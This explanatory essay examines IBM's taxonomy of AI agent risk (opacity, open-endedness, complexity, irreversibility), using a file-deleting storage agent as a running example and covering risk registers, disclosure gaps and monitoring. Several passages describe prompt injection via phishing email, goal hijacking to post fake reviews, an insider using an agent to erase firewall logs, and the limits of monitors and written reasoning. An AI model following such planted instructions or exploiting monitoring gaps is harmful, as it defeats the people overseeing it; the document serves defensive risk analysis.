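# Opacity, open-endedness, complexity and irreversibility as sources of risk in autonomous AI agents

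## What an AI agent is, and what it means for a property to be a source of risk

IBM's *AI agents* (2025), a paper by the company's AI Ethics Board, attributes many of the risks of AI agents to four properties of these systems, namely opacity, open-endedness, complexity and irreversibility. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little step-by-step human direction. Many lists of AI risk begin with harms, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and work back to the systems that might cause them. People who build a taxonomy on properties instead start with what an agent is like and trace what could follow from it.

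### The agent loop

Suppose a company wants to spend less on cloud storage, the disk space it rents from an outside provider. An employee asks a chatbot for help, and it suggests deleting duplicates, moving old files to a cheaper class of storage and looking for forgotten backups. The chatbot only produces text, so no stored files change until the employee decides which suggestions are sensible and carries them out.

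Now the company gives the same goal to an agent with 20 tools, which are functions the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. They include tools for reading, moving and deleting files, sending email and calling another agent. The agent's language model first drafts a plan, perhaps to find the largest folders and check which are still in use. It then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names one tool and gives the details, such as a request to list all folders by size. Ordinary software around the model, rather than the model itself, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses that result to write the next call, and the cycle repeats until it writes a closing report instead of another call.

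Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* reduces an AI agent to one line of code: `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()`. The model's output therefore determines both whether there is a next step and what it is. A chatbot's mistake is only text on a screen until somebody acts on it, whereas a mistake in the agent's loop becomes part of the input to the next step. If the mistaken step deleted files, they are already gone.

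IBM counts older rule-based programs as agents, but most of today's agents run on language models. Six cyber security agencies from five countries write in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that, unlike traditional language-model systems, these agents act autonomously, work towards underspecified objectives and make long-term plans. Such a system combines a language model with tools, outside data sources, memory and planning routines, and some systems can create further agents for parts of a job. An agent also has the language model's weaknesses, such as prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in material the agent reads and the agent follows it as if its user had given it. For example, an agent that monitors a mailbox might follow an instruction in a phishing email to download malware.

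The common standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents find and call tools offered by outside servers. An MCP server is a program that makes tools available to the application containing the language model. In the example, the storage provider might run one server for the file tools, and the email supplier might run another. Under the specification, the application must get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, and developers should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless they trust the server. The protocol cannot enforce these rules, so whether they are followed depends on who builds the application and how the user sets it up. The coding agent Claude Code, for instance, has a "dangerously-skip-permissions" mode that lets it call tools without asking the user first.

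*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) separates an agent's autonomy from its action space. In the paper, autonomy means how far the agent gets without further direction, which depends on its configuration. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, given its tools and permissions. The number of tools is a poor measure of the action space. A delete tool counts as one tool whether it works only on a folder of temporary files or on the whole account, but in the second case the agent can destroy everything the company stores. Tools also differ in generality, and one that operates a web browser or runs arbitrary code allows more actions than a dozen tools that each do one narrow thing.

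Stein also sorts tools by what they do directly. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. In a collection of 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. "Use" here means downloads, which Stein could obtain for 3,854 servers, and a downloaded tool may never run. Software development also accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figure describes programmers better than other users. Still, it is fairly clear that people are increasingly equipping agents to change things as well as observe them.

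When an agent finishes or goes wrong, it leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results. In the storage example, the trace would include the list of folders, the text in which the model chose one, the call that deleted that folder and the provider's confirmation. IBM's consultants examine an agent's entire trace to check whether each action brought it closer to the goal and to find steps it repeats needlessly.

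### Source, event and impact

Suppose the storage agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for three years, deletes it, and reports the saving. The folder held the only copies of old payroll records, which the company was obliged to keep. When a former employee later needs proof of the years she worked there, the company cannot provide it.

The risk event is the thing that goes wrong, here the deletion of the wrong folder. The impact is the damage that results. The company has breached its duty to keep records, and the former employee cannot prove her claim. The risk source is the property or condition that made such harm more likely or worse. Here, the agent could permanently delete any folder in the account without a person's approval. The trigger was the faulty inference from "nobody opens this" to "nobody needs this". Triggers vary from case to case, but the risk source was in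 place from the day the company switched the agent on.

These distinctions come from general risk management. ISO's international standard *Risk management* (2018) defines a risk source as an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". The words "in combination" matter especially when the element is a property. The power to delete harms nobody by itself, and a faulty inference in a chatbot's answer may harm nobody either, but together they destroy the company's records. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) concludes from the definition that risk sources lie causally upstream of harms, and notes that some other standards use the word "hazard" for essentially the same concept.

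There is good precedent for calling a property a source of risk, though not everyone would. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary of the international guidance on AI risk by the American standards institute ANSI, lists lack of transparency, level of automation and complexity of environment as risk sources, and all of these describe a system or its setting. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), who have built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risk, reserve the term "vulnerability" in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* for properties that make a system susceptible to a risk source. On a strict reading of that definition, the missing approval step would be a vulnerability and the faulty inference would be the risk source.

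Golpayegani and colleagues also divide what follows the event into consequences and impacts. A consequence is the direct outcome for somebody's objectives, and an impact is the effect of that outcome on individuals, groups, society or the environment. They made this distinction because ISO's standards define risk in terms of the organisation, whereas the EU AI Act focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that recorded only its own exposure to a fine would leave out the impact on the former employee.

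The same analysis applies when somebody intends the damage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs even when the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. The agencies don't describe what happens next, so the table gives the likely impact.

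| | Storage agent | Update agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Permanent deletion of any folder, with no approval | Broad write access, whoever makes the request |
| Trigger | Faulty inference that unopened means unneeded | An insider's request |
| Risk event | Deletion of the payroll folder | Deletion of the firewall logs |
| Impact | Breach of a legal duty; a former employee without proof | No record with which to investigate an intrusion |

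Source, event and impact are roles in a chain, and one occurrence can play more than one. ISO notes that an event can itself be a risk source. For example, if a backup program runs the night after the deletion and copies the now-empty folder over the last good backup, the deletion becomes the source of a further loss.

A list that mixes the roles will count one failure several times. Suppose the company's register of AI risks has the entries "excessive permissions", "misunderstood goal", "deletion of wrong files", "data loss" and "breach of record-keeping rules". The payroll incident fits all five, so an employee who tallies incidents against the register will add five marks for one deletion, but might add only two for an email sent to the wrong address. The totals then reflect how finely the register describes each kind of failure, so they are useless for deciding where to spend money. Separate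 lists are also shorter. The vocabulary by Golpayegani and colleagues has 44 risk sources, 4 consequences and 5 impacts, 53 terms in all. A single list with an entry for every combination would need 880, though many of these would make no sense.

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) proposes that financial firms assign each incident in their risk registers to exactly one primary event, however many causes and impacts it has. Prompt injection is then a cause, and the resulting payment or data transfer is the event. This is useful in practice because a control that blocks unapproved payments works regardless of what caused the payment.

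It is hard to keep the cause of an event out of its definition. Politano classes an action as "unauthorized execution" if an attacker's input redirected the agent, and as "autonomous policy violation" if the agent overstepped its limits without outside manipulation. By that test, the loss of the payroll folder changes category if the agent acted on a sentence that somebody had planted in a file, even though the same tool deleted the same records. International guidance has a similar overlap. Deussen (2022), in slides for an ISO/IEC workshop, listed transparency among the matters that AI risks relate to, and lack of transparency among their causes. Both are defensible, since a missing explanation can wrong the person who was owed it and can also hide other errors. But anyone counting cases has to decide which role they mean.

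### New risks and amplified risks

IBM's paper lists only risks that are new with agents or that amplify risks already present in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. It labels each risk as one or the other, usually with a reason.

A property of an agent can amplify risk by making harm more frequent. Suppose the language model wrongly marks one folder in 100 as disposable, whether it runs in a chatbot or in an agent. If the employee who reads the chatbot's list catches nine out of ten such mistakes, the company wrongly loses one folder in 1,000. An agent that deletes without a check loses one in 100, so the harm is ten times as frequent even though the model's error rate is the same. A property can also make harm more severe without making it more frequent. If deleted files don't go to a recycle bin, a wrong deletion destroys the records instead of causing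 an hour's annoyance. Both count as an increase in risk under the EU AI Act, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

A new risk is one that could not have arisen in the plain model. IBM includes "function-calling hallucination" in this category, meaning that an agent calls the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong details. A system without tools cannot make this mistake. But the distinction between new and amplified risks is less clear than the labels suggest, because hallucination, the confident production of false output, is an old fault of language models, and only its expression as a tool call is new. The payroll incident could be classed as a new risk if it is described as a wrong deletion, since a chatbot cannot delete anything, or as an amplified old risk if it is described as bad advice about which files matter.

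IBM's paper labels the risk of an agent leaking confidential data according to who receives the data. A leak to a user is an amplified risk, while a leak to other tools or agents is a new one. The paper attributes both to the agent having many components and being able to perform actions, so one property can create a new risk and amplify an old one at the same time. The distinction is useful mainly to a company that already has safeguards for chatbots. Such a company has a control for an amplified risk that may need tightening, but its old checklist probably has no entry for a new risk.

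### Examining properties before harm occurs

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) carefully sorts reported incidents by the harm done and, separately, by the underlying issue that led to it. This shows which harms have been frequent among those incidents. But a classification based on real cases can't include harms that haven't happened yet, so it offers little help with a kind of system that companies have only just begun to use.

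Engineers can inspect an agent's properties before it starts work. For the storage agent, they can go through its 20 tools, mark those that change something, check which folders each can reach and find out whether the provider keeps deleted files. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue of risk sources partly as a checklist for engineers who must decide whether a model is fit for release. The EU's code of practice also requires providers of general-purpose models to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These include its propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and its affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do. The approach is not limited to agents. Steimers and Schneider published a taxonomy of the sources of AI risk in 2022, which the MIT AI Risk Repository summarises in *Sources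 of Risk of AI Systems*.

Tools can give some early indication of what agents will soon do. Stein found that a developer had published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August.

Inspecting an agent's properties early does not show how often harm will occur. Stein writes that a large action space "does not itself constitute harm". Gipiškis and colleagues likewise do not claim that the items in their catalogue are equally likely or equally severe, and they warn readers not to treat it as complete. An engineer who finds that the storage agent can permanently delete files knows that a wrong deletion would be final, but needs tests and experience to learn how often the agent will delete the wrong folder.

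## The four-property scheme published by IBM in 2025

IBM's AI Ethics Board, which decides the company's policies on AI ethics, published its paper on agents in March 2025 and called it "version one". IBM also published German and Portuguese editions, *KI-Agenten* (2025) and *Agentes de IA* (2025). The board derives the four properties in less than a page, by listing what agents can do and inferring the properties from that. It then sets out 22 risks, challenges and societal impacts.

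### From kinds of action to properties

IBM begins with three kinds of action. An agent can affect the physical or digital world, it can consult resources and use tools, and it can choose which resources, tools or other agents to work with. The storage agent consults a resource when it lists folders by size, makes a choice when it picks the delete tool over the tool for moving files, and affects the world when it deletes the folder. The kinds overlap because a single deletion involves a choice, a tool and an effect.

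The board then adds autonomy, meaning that agents can do all this without continuous human oversight. Autonomy comes in degrees, and the board treats it as a contributor to risk separate from the four properties. The board writes that agents "can have" the four properties, so a particular agent may lack one of them.

In this account, irreversibility results from acting on the world. Open-endedness is the agent's freedom to choose its resources, tools and partners, which the board warns may make unexpected actions more likely. Complexity results from open-endedness and grows with it.

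The board doesn't explain how open-endedness leads to complexity, but arithmetic makes the link plausible. A script that always makes the same five tool calls can run in only one way. An agent that freely chooses each of five calls from 20 tools has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, not counting the details of each call. With 40 tools there are 102.4 million. No engineer can test all of these sequences, so someone who understands every tool may still be unable to predict what the agent will do.

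Opacity is the only one of the four properties that the board doesn't derive from a kind of action. The board attributes it to "limited visibility" into the agent's inner workings and interactions, which is closer to a definition than a cause.

### Five entries from the risk table

The board lists 13 risks, five challenges and four societal impacts. It labels six of the 22 entries "new" and 16 "amplified", and gives a reason for every risk and challenge. The societal impacts, such as job losses, have only a label. Text copied from the English PDF is worth checking against the page, because some labels and reasons end up beside the wrong entry. All 22 labels are the same in the German and Portuguese editions.

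IBM considers function-calling hallucination, or a mistaken tool call, a new risk because agents can consult tools and take actions. Both reasons are kinds of action, and IBM mentions none of the four properties here. They aren't needed to explain the risk, which would exist in an agent with one tool and a perfectly readable trace.

The board uses "data bias" to mean that an agent changes a dataset or database and so biases a resource that other people, or the agent itself, will use later. For example, an agent tidying a company's file of job applicants might delete every record with an address format it doesn't recognise. A recruiter who later searches the file would find few applicants from abroad, and might not know that there had been more. The board calls this risk new because the agent acts on the world and is open-ended. The risk clearly depends on the agent's ability to act, but it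 is less clear that it depends on open-endedness, since the same thing would happen if an engineer had told the agent exactly which file to tidy and which tool to use.

Open-endedness matters more in attacks on external resources, another new risk. Attackers plant or exploit a weakness in a tool, database, service or other agent the agent relies on. In one of the board's examples, a user wants the agent to post questions about a product, and an attacker changes its goal so that it posts favourable reviews instead. The board attributes the risk to the agent's ability to act, its access to more resources, and open-endedness together with the complexity it causes. Each resource the agent might choose is another place to attack it. If the agent can consult any website, a company can't inspect them all in advance the way it could inspect three approved databases.

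"Unexplainable and untraceable actions" is an amplified risk. Explanations of what an agent did, and records of the sources it used, may be imprecise or impossible to obtain. The board's reason is that it is hard to trace how different components, including language models, influenced the final action. This reason largely restates the risk. It also describes opacity and complexity without naming them, so counting how often the board names each property will understate how much it relies on these two.

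The last example, reproducibility, is classed as a new challenge, with open-endedness as the only reason given. An investigator who wants to repeat the storage agent's run may find that the provider has since changed the file tools. But this problem comes from depending on outside tools, so even an agent with one fixed tool has it. The label "new" is also debatable, because a plain model can already give different answers to the same question. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's wider catalogue of AI risks, lists this non-determinism among the factors that led people to identify new risks in generative models, before agents became a concern.

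### How often each property serves as a reason

The table below counts the 18 reasons in IBM's paper that name each property. One reason can name several.

| Property | Reasons that name it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Open-endedness | 7 | Data bias, attacks on external resources, trust mismatch, maintenance, reproducibility, accountability, compliance |
| Complexity | 6 | Attacks on external resources, trust mismatch, evaluation, maintenance, accountability, compliance |
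| Opacity | 0 | None by name; "lack of transparency" is a reason for the compliance challenge |
| Irreversibility | 0 | None |

"Trust mismatch" is the board's term for attacks that cross from a less trusted part of a system into a more trusted one.

The board names any of the four properties in only eight of its 18 reasons, those for all five challenges and three of the 13 risks. For the risks, it relies far more on the fact that agents act, which it mentions in ten of the 13 reasons. So the properties mostly explain why agents are hard to evaluate and maintain, and why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. The board usually explains the harmful events by what agents can do.

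These counts of words depend on how finely the board divided its entries. Open-endedness and complexity would each have one fewer mention if the board had merged attacks on external resources with trust mismatch. Irreversibility would have none under any grouping, because it appears in neither the reasons nor the descriptions of the risks.

Many of an agent's actions can be undone. If the storage agent moves a file to a cheaper class of storage, an employee can move it back. This weakens one defence of the scheme, which is that irreversibility comes from an agent's actions and so is implicit wherever the board cites them. The specific phrase about actions that affect the world also appears in only two reasons, those for data bias and discriminatory actions.

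A better defence is that irreversibility makes almost any harm on the list more severe, so assigning it to one row would be arbitrary. This reasoning is sound, but the board's table has no severity column for recording that effect.

Because of this omission, a company that works through the table row by row will find no question about which of its agent's actions it can undo.

The board's advice also lacks a practice aimed at irreversibility. IBM lists seven practices that its consultants use to reduce the risks of agents. Recording an agent's actions and examining its trace address opacity, giving it only the tools it needs limits open-endedness, and testing components both alone and together deals with complexity. None of the seven provides a way to restore an earlier state or requires a person to approve a permanent action, though giving an agent fewer tools may rule out some permanent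 actions.

Opacity has a different problem, because the board treats it as both a source of risk and a risk. It is one of the four properties, but "lack of transparency" also has its own row as a risk and is given as a reason for the compliance challenge. The word "opaqueness" occurs once in the table, in the description of misplaced trust, where opacity and open-endedness make it hard for users to judge how far to rely on an agent. In the terms of ISO's risk standard, the board has put a source and what follows from it in the same list.

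IBM later added "harmful and irreversible consequences" to its list of new challenges in *AI for business*, a sales ebook for its governance software. This entry describes an outcome, and because the ebook doesn't explain its entries, readers don't learn which property leads to it. The revised list also includes "traceability" as a new challenge and "unexplainable or untraceable actions" as an amplified risk, although the two are hard to tell apart.

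### Whether the properties are independent

Complexity and open-endedness appear together in the table, as we would expect if complexity follows from open-endedness. Five of the six reasons that mention complexity also mention open-endedness. The sixth is given for the evaluation challenge, whose description mentions both. The table therefore contains no case in which an agent system's complexity causes problems by itself.

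Open-endedness is one of several causes of complexity. Suppose a company links 12 agents in a fixed order, so that each passes its result to the next and none can choose a tool or partner. The system is not open-ended in the board's sense, but an error in the second agent's work can still show up in the twelfth's in a form nobody expected. Conversely, an agent that picks one of 1,000 search tools, makes one call and stops is very open-ended but not very complex.

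*Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI*, a later IBM web page that summarises the paper, gives another cause of complexity, which is that agents "learn and adapt", making their inner workings harder to analyse. Stryker's *AI agent governance*, also on IBM's website, links the new challenges for governance to agents that decide on the fly and adapt to changing conditions. An engineer can reduce complexity that comes from free choice by shortening the list of tools, but complexity that comes from learning requires limiting what the agent retains between jobs or testing it again as it changes. An agent with three tools and a growing memory would be fairly simple by the paper's account but increasingly complex by the web page's.

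The web page also changes the account of irreversibility, connecting it to the lack of continuous human oversight, which raises the chance that an agent will take an irreversible action. But oversight doesn't make an action reversible. An employee who must approve each deletion may stop an agent from deleting the payroll folder, but if she approves it by mistake, the records are still lost. The original derivation is clearer on this point, though it is also incomplete. An agent that pastes confidential text into an outside search engine is only consulting a resource, but nobody can undo the disclosure. The web page improves on the paper in one respect, by adding that data bias could become irreversible if it spreads undetected.

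This dependence can make it misleading to add up an agent's scores on the four properties. Suppose an engineer cuts the storage agent's tools from 20 to three and removes permanent deletion. The number of possible five-call sequences falls from 3.2 million to 243, the trace becomes easier to follow, and the worst permanent action is gone. Adding up the scores would count this one change as four improvements. The properties are still worth considering separately when choosing controls, because a recycle bin makes deletions reversible without making the agent simpler or easier to understand.

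### The AI Risk Atlas

The board's table soon became part of the AI Risk Atlas, IBM's online catalogue of AI risks. The Atlas began as an interactive version of the board's earlier work on foundation models, described in IBM's *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models*. By February 2025, a month before the agent paper, IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025) had tags that separated the risks of traditional AI from those that generative AI amplifies. The labels in the agent paper extend this system to AI agents.

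The Atlas sorts risks by where they originate. Golpayegani and colleagues list its categories as training data, inference (the running of a trained model), output, non-technical and agentic. Bagehorn and colleagues added the agentic category in the July 2025 version of their paper. It has 22 of the catalogue's 95 entries, the same number as the board's table. But "agentic" describes a type of system rather than a place where a problem can start, so it overlaps with the other categories. A function-calling hallucination, for instance, is an agentic risk that arises during inference. The overlap also produces duplicates, such as the effect of agents on human agency, which appears under both "agentic" and "non-technical".

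The Atlas did not keep the four properties as a way of organising its entries. *Function calling hallucination risk for AI* (2025), IBM's Atlas page for that risk, has a description, an explanation of why it matters and the tag "Specific to agentic AI", but not the board's reasons. A few other entries still mention open-endedness or complexity in their descriptions. The label for data bias introduced by an agent also changed, from "new" in the board's paper to "amplified" in the version of the Atlas that Bagehorn and colleagues published four months later, with no explanation.

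The Atlas does more to connect taxonomies. Companies that have already sorted their risks under one framework have little desire to start again under another, so Bagehorn and colleagues built Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of open-source tools that stores several taxonomies in a common format and provides a crosswalk, which maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. The taxonomies include the MIT AI Risk Repository, the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, and the top ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation. A company can also describe how it intends to use AI and have a language model suggest which risks apply. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* includes a sample run from November 2025 in which the tool, by then renamed, loads 556 risks.

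The crosswalk can link entries that are related but different. The Atlas connects hallucination to a near-synonym, "confabulation", in NIST's framework, and to "overreliance" in OWASP's list. Overreliance is a person's mistake in trusting a false output, and the Atlas has a separate entry for it. Using the links to add up incidents from different taxonomies would therefore combine models' errors with users' errors.

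### IBM's commercial interest

The board's paper promotes two products that IBM sells: watsonx Orchestrate, which customers use to build and run agents, and watsonx.governance, which they use to monitor them. IBM promises in the paper that Orchestrate will show users how an agent chose its tools and that watsonx.governance will detect hallucinated tool calls. IBM has reason to present the risks of agents as manageable because it sells agents, and as numerous because it also sells governance software.

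Neither interest makes any entry in the table wrong, and most of the risks are plausible. But the paper is much more specific about benefits than about risks. IBM reports that its personnel assistant AskHR handles 94% of employees' queries and resolves about 10.1 million interactions a year. The board gives no figures on how often any of the 22 risks, challenges and impacts occurs.

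## Opacity: how limited visibility lets errors continue

IBM's board never names opacity as the reason for a risk, perhaps because limited visibility seldom starts a failure. If the storage agent files a payroll record under marketing, the cause is a faulty inference, which the agent would probably have made even with an engineer watching. But the engineer would have stopped the agent after the first record. If nobody is watching, the misfiling continues, and by the time somebody notices, it may be hard to tell what caused it or who was responsible.

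### What people cannot see

The model's internal computation is the hardest part of an agent to understand. A language model produces each word by doing arithmetic with billions of numbers, which its developer adjusts during training. An engineer who had all these numbers still couldn't tell from them why the model treats an unopened folder as unneeded. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), even an expert typically doesn't know how a machine-learning system identified a pattern, or what the pattern is.

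The reasons for a particular action can also be unclear. Many agents write out their reasoning before a tool call, but this text is an imperfect record of what produced the action. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating it as reliable evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

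Interactions between agents can also hide errors. Suppose the storage agent asks a second agent whether anyone uses a folder. The second agent replies "no recent activity", and the storage agent takes this as permission to delete. Each agent's trace looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to read both to see the mistake. Memory can hide errors too. Zhu and colleagues point out that current tools for interpreting AI don't show which memories an agent stored, retrieved or ignored, so an investigator may not learn that the agent acted on an outdated note.

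Finally, developers and deployers may not disclose what they know. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "capability opacity" for the lack of a structured account of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, and what evidence it can provide afterwards. This is fairly easy to fix. The storage company could list its agent's 20 tools and their permissions in an afternoon, without understanding how the model works.

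*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 distinction between three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning may process information so differently from human reasoning that it is hard to follow. Explanations can help with the last two, but not with secrecy, which the owner may have good reason to want.

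Burrell's distinction works well for undisclosed test results (secrecy) and the model's arithmetic (machine learning), but less well for interactions. For example, the message "no recent activity" is in plain English and nobody tried to conceal it, but an investigator may be unable to read it because no one saved it.

Opacity also depends on who is looking. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) builds on Burrell to argue that a system can be understandable in principle but opaque in practice to a particular user, and that technical illiteracy is only one of the human limits that can cause this. Lack of time is another. A 4,000-line trace may be clear to an engineer with a free afternoon, but it is opaque to the same engineer if she has ten minutes to decide whether to shut the agent down.

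### How long an error continues

Suppose the storage agent develops a fault and begins to misfile 50 records an hour, day and night. The company audits its files once a week. The fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the week, so on average it runs for half a week, or 84 hours, before the audit finds it. By then the agent has misfiled 4,200 records. With an hourly check, the fault runs for half an hour on average and affects 25 records. The same fault therefore affects 168 times as many records with a weekly audit as with an hourly check.

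This assumes every check detects the fault. If each check detects it with probability *p*, the company needs 1/*p* checks on average, and the average delay is *T*(1/*p* − ½) when checks are *T* hours apart.

| Interval between checks | Chance that a check notices | Average delay | Records misfiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 100% | 84 hours | 4,200 |
| One week | 50% | 252 hours | 12,600 |
| One hour | 100% | 0.5 hours | 25 |
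| One hour | 10% | 9.5 hours | 475 |

A crude hourly check that misses the fault nine times out of ten therefore finds it much sooner, on average, than a perfect weekly audit. But the formula holds only if each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. A program that only checks whether every record is in a folder will never detect records in the wrong folder, however often it runs.

Some errors don't show up in any single record. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to keep hiring the people who will contribute most to a company over the long term. It screens CVs, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and later analyses how the new employees perform. A bias in its choices could become entrenched before anyone notices, because each rejection looks plausible and the agent also produces the evidence about whether its choices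 were good. The company would have to compare groups of applicants over months, since checking individual decisions more often wouldn't help much. The worst effects might appear only in a comparison of many companies that use such agents.

### Finding the cause and the person responsible

Once the company knows about the misfiling, it has to find the cause. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual methods for explaining AI are poorly suited to this, because researchers designed them for a single model that turns one input into one output. An investigator might have a map of the words the model weighted most and a log of the agent's tool calls. These are in different units, so she can't compare them to decide whether the model misread a record or chose the wrong tool. The problem gets worse with more components.

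One of their examples is SHAP, a widely used method that divides the credit for a result among the inputs that contributed to it. It compares results with and without each input, over every possible combination. If an agent needs all four of its components, for perception, planning, reasoning and tool use, only the complete set out of 16 combinations can do the job. SHAP therefore gives each component a quarter of the credit for a success. In a failed run, all 16 combinations fail, so each component gets zero and the investigator can't tell which one was at fault.

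The argument is sound for SHAP, but Zhu and colleagues reviewed existing work and ran no experiments, so they don't show how often investigators fail in practice. An engineer can also use the simpler method of replacing one step's output with a correct one, rerunning the agent from there and seeing whether the failure disappears. This requires a saved copy of the earlier state and tools that still behave as they did, so IBM's challenge of reproducibility applies here too.

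It can also be hard to tell whose request an action served. Suppose the payroll manager asks the storage agent to tidy the salary files, and that same afternoon a marketing assistant asks it to send some material to an outside agency. The log later shows only that "storage agent" read a salary file and shared a document with the agency. It doesn't show whether the agent read the file for the payroll manager, as it was supposed to, or for the marketing assistant, in which case the company may have leaked its employees' salaries.

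Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that ordinary logs can't, in general, establish which job an agent's action belonged to. A delegation is the authority a person gives an agent for a particular job. If no log entry records which delegation an action belongs to, several ways of assigning actions to jobs fit the same log. Six actions and two jobs allow 2⁶, or 64, assignments. The paper's example is flawed as printed, because the two assignments it contrasts put the same three actions in the first job. The proof doesn't depend on the example, though the result comes close to being true by definition. In practice, an investigator could often make a good guess from the timing of the actions or the contents of the files.

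The paper is more useful as a guide to what a company should record. Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis software company Splunk, propose a gateway between the agent and its tools that attaches the delegation to each action as it happens. A session number isn't enough, because one job may run over several sessions when the agent retries a step or passes part of the work to another agent. The gateway records that the agent read, wrote, shared or invoked something, without storing the content. An investigator could tell from this record whether the agent read the salary file for the marketing assistant, but not why it did so.

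People outside the company are in a weaker position. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) identifies opacity as one of the most critical problems for victims who must prove causation, whether under fault-based or product liability. The former employee whose payroll records disappeared would have to show that the agent deleted them, and that they weren't lost years earlier when the company changed its software. The company holds the logs that could prove this, if it kept any.

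### How far to trust the agent

According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a person who delegates work to an agent needs an accurate idea of how well it performs, or a resource that provides one. How confident the agent sounds is a poor guide, since current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

An average success rate can also mislead by hiding where an agent fails. Suppose the storage agent correctly files 99% of typed records but only 60% of scanned ones, and one record in 20 is a scan. Its overall accuracy is about 97%. An employee who sees only that figure will trust the agent too much with scans, and may waste time checking typed records that are nearly always right.

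Explanations don't always solve this problem, and they may affect experts and laypeople differently. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. An experienced archivist might therefore accept a wrong explanation of a filing decision because it is the one she would have given.

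### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best available figures on disclosure in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They looked for information publicly available as of 31 December 2025 on 45 topics for each of 30 widely used general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Eight of the topics concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries on those topics were empty. If both totals count gaps in the same way, these eight topics account for 18% of the index's entries but about 59% of its gaps.

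| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety entries |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and that only three agents had documented third-party testing. Nine had published scores on capability tests. Much of the available safety information describes the underlying model, and only four agents had their own safety document, or system card. This gap is serious because a model's test results don't cover the tools and permissions that a developer adds later. For instance, a test of the storage agent's language model couldn't show that the finished agent can delete the whole account.

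Developers differed widely. Information was available on all eight safety topics for Claude Code, but on only one topic each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

The index also covers what users can see while an agent works. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another six show a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach a limit. Seeing a fault is of little use to someone who can't stop the agent, and four agents that act autonomously, including IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to stop them.

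An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, but the developer may still have run the tests. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents. They asked every company to correct its entries, but only four gave substantive comments. The index therefore measures disclosure and can't show which agents are safe. However, a customer choosing between two products usually has only the public information too.

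Even a developer willing to share information may have little to disclose about the finished agent. HubSpot, for example, sells a platform on which businesses configure their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with these agents, and the customers have no way to inspect the underlying model.

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems as of the end of 2024 and found a published safety policy for 19.4% of them. The newer edition found references to a safety framework for half of its agents. The difference doesn't establish that disclosure has improved, because the previous edition included many academic projects and the newer one is limited to prominent products.

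### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three measures to make agents more visible. One is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's outputs showing that they come from an agent, and possibly which one. The storage provider would then see that a request to delete a folder came from an agent rather than an employee. The label can also point to information such as who operates the agent, which tools it has and what tests its model has passed. A provider could refuse permanent deletions from any agent that lacked certain guarantees.

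Real-time monitoring software examines an agent's actions as they happen and flags or blocks suspicious ones. This shortens the delay in detection the most. It works best for clear rules, such as a limit on how many files an agent may delete in an hour. When an action breaks the rule, the deployer could pause the action until the user confirms it. A monitor can only detect problems that are recognisable at the time, so it would miss the hiring agent's gradual bias.

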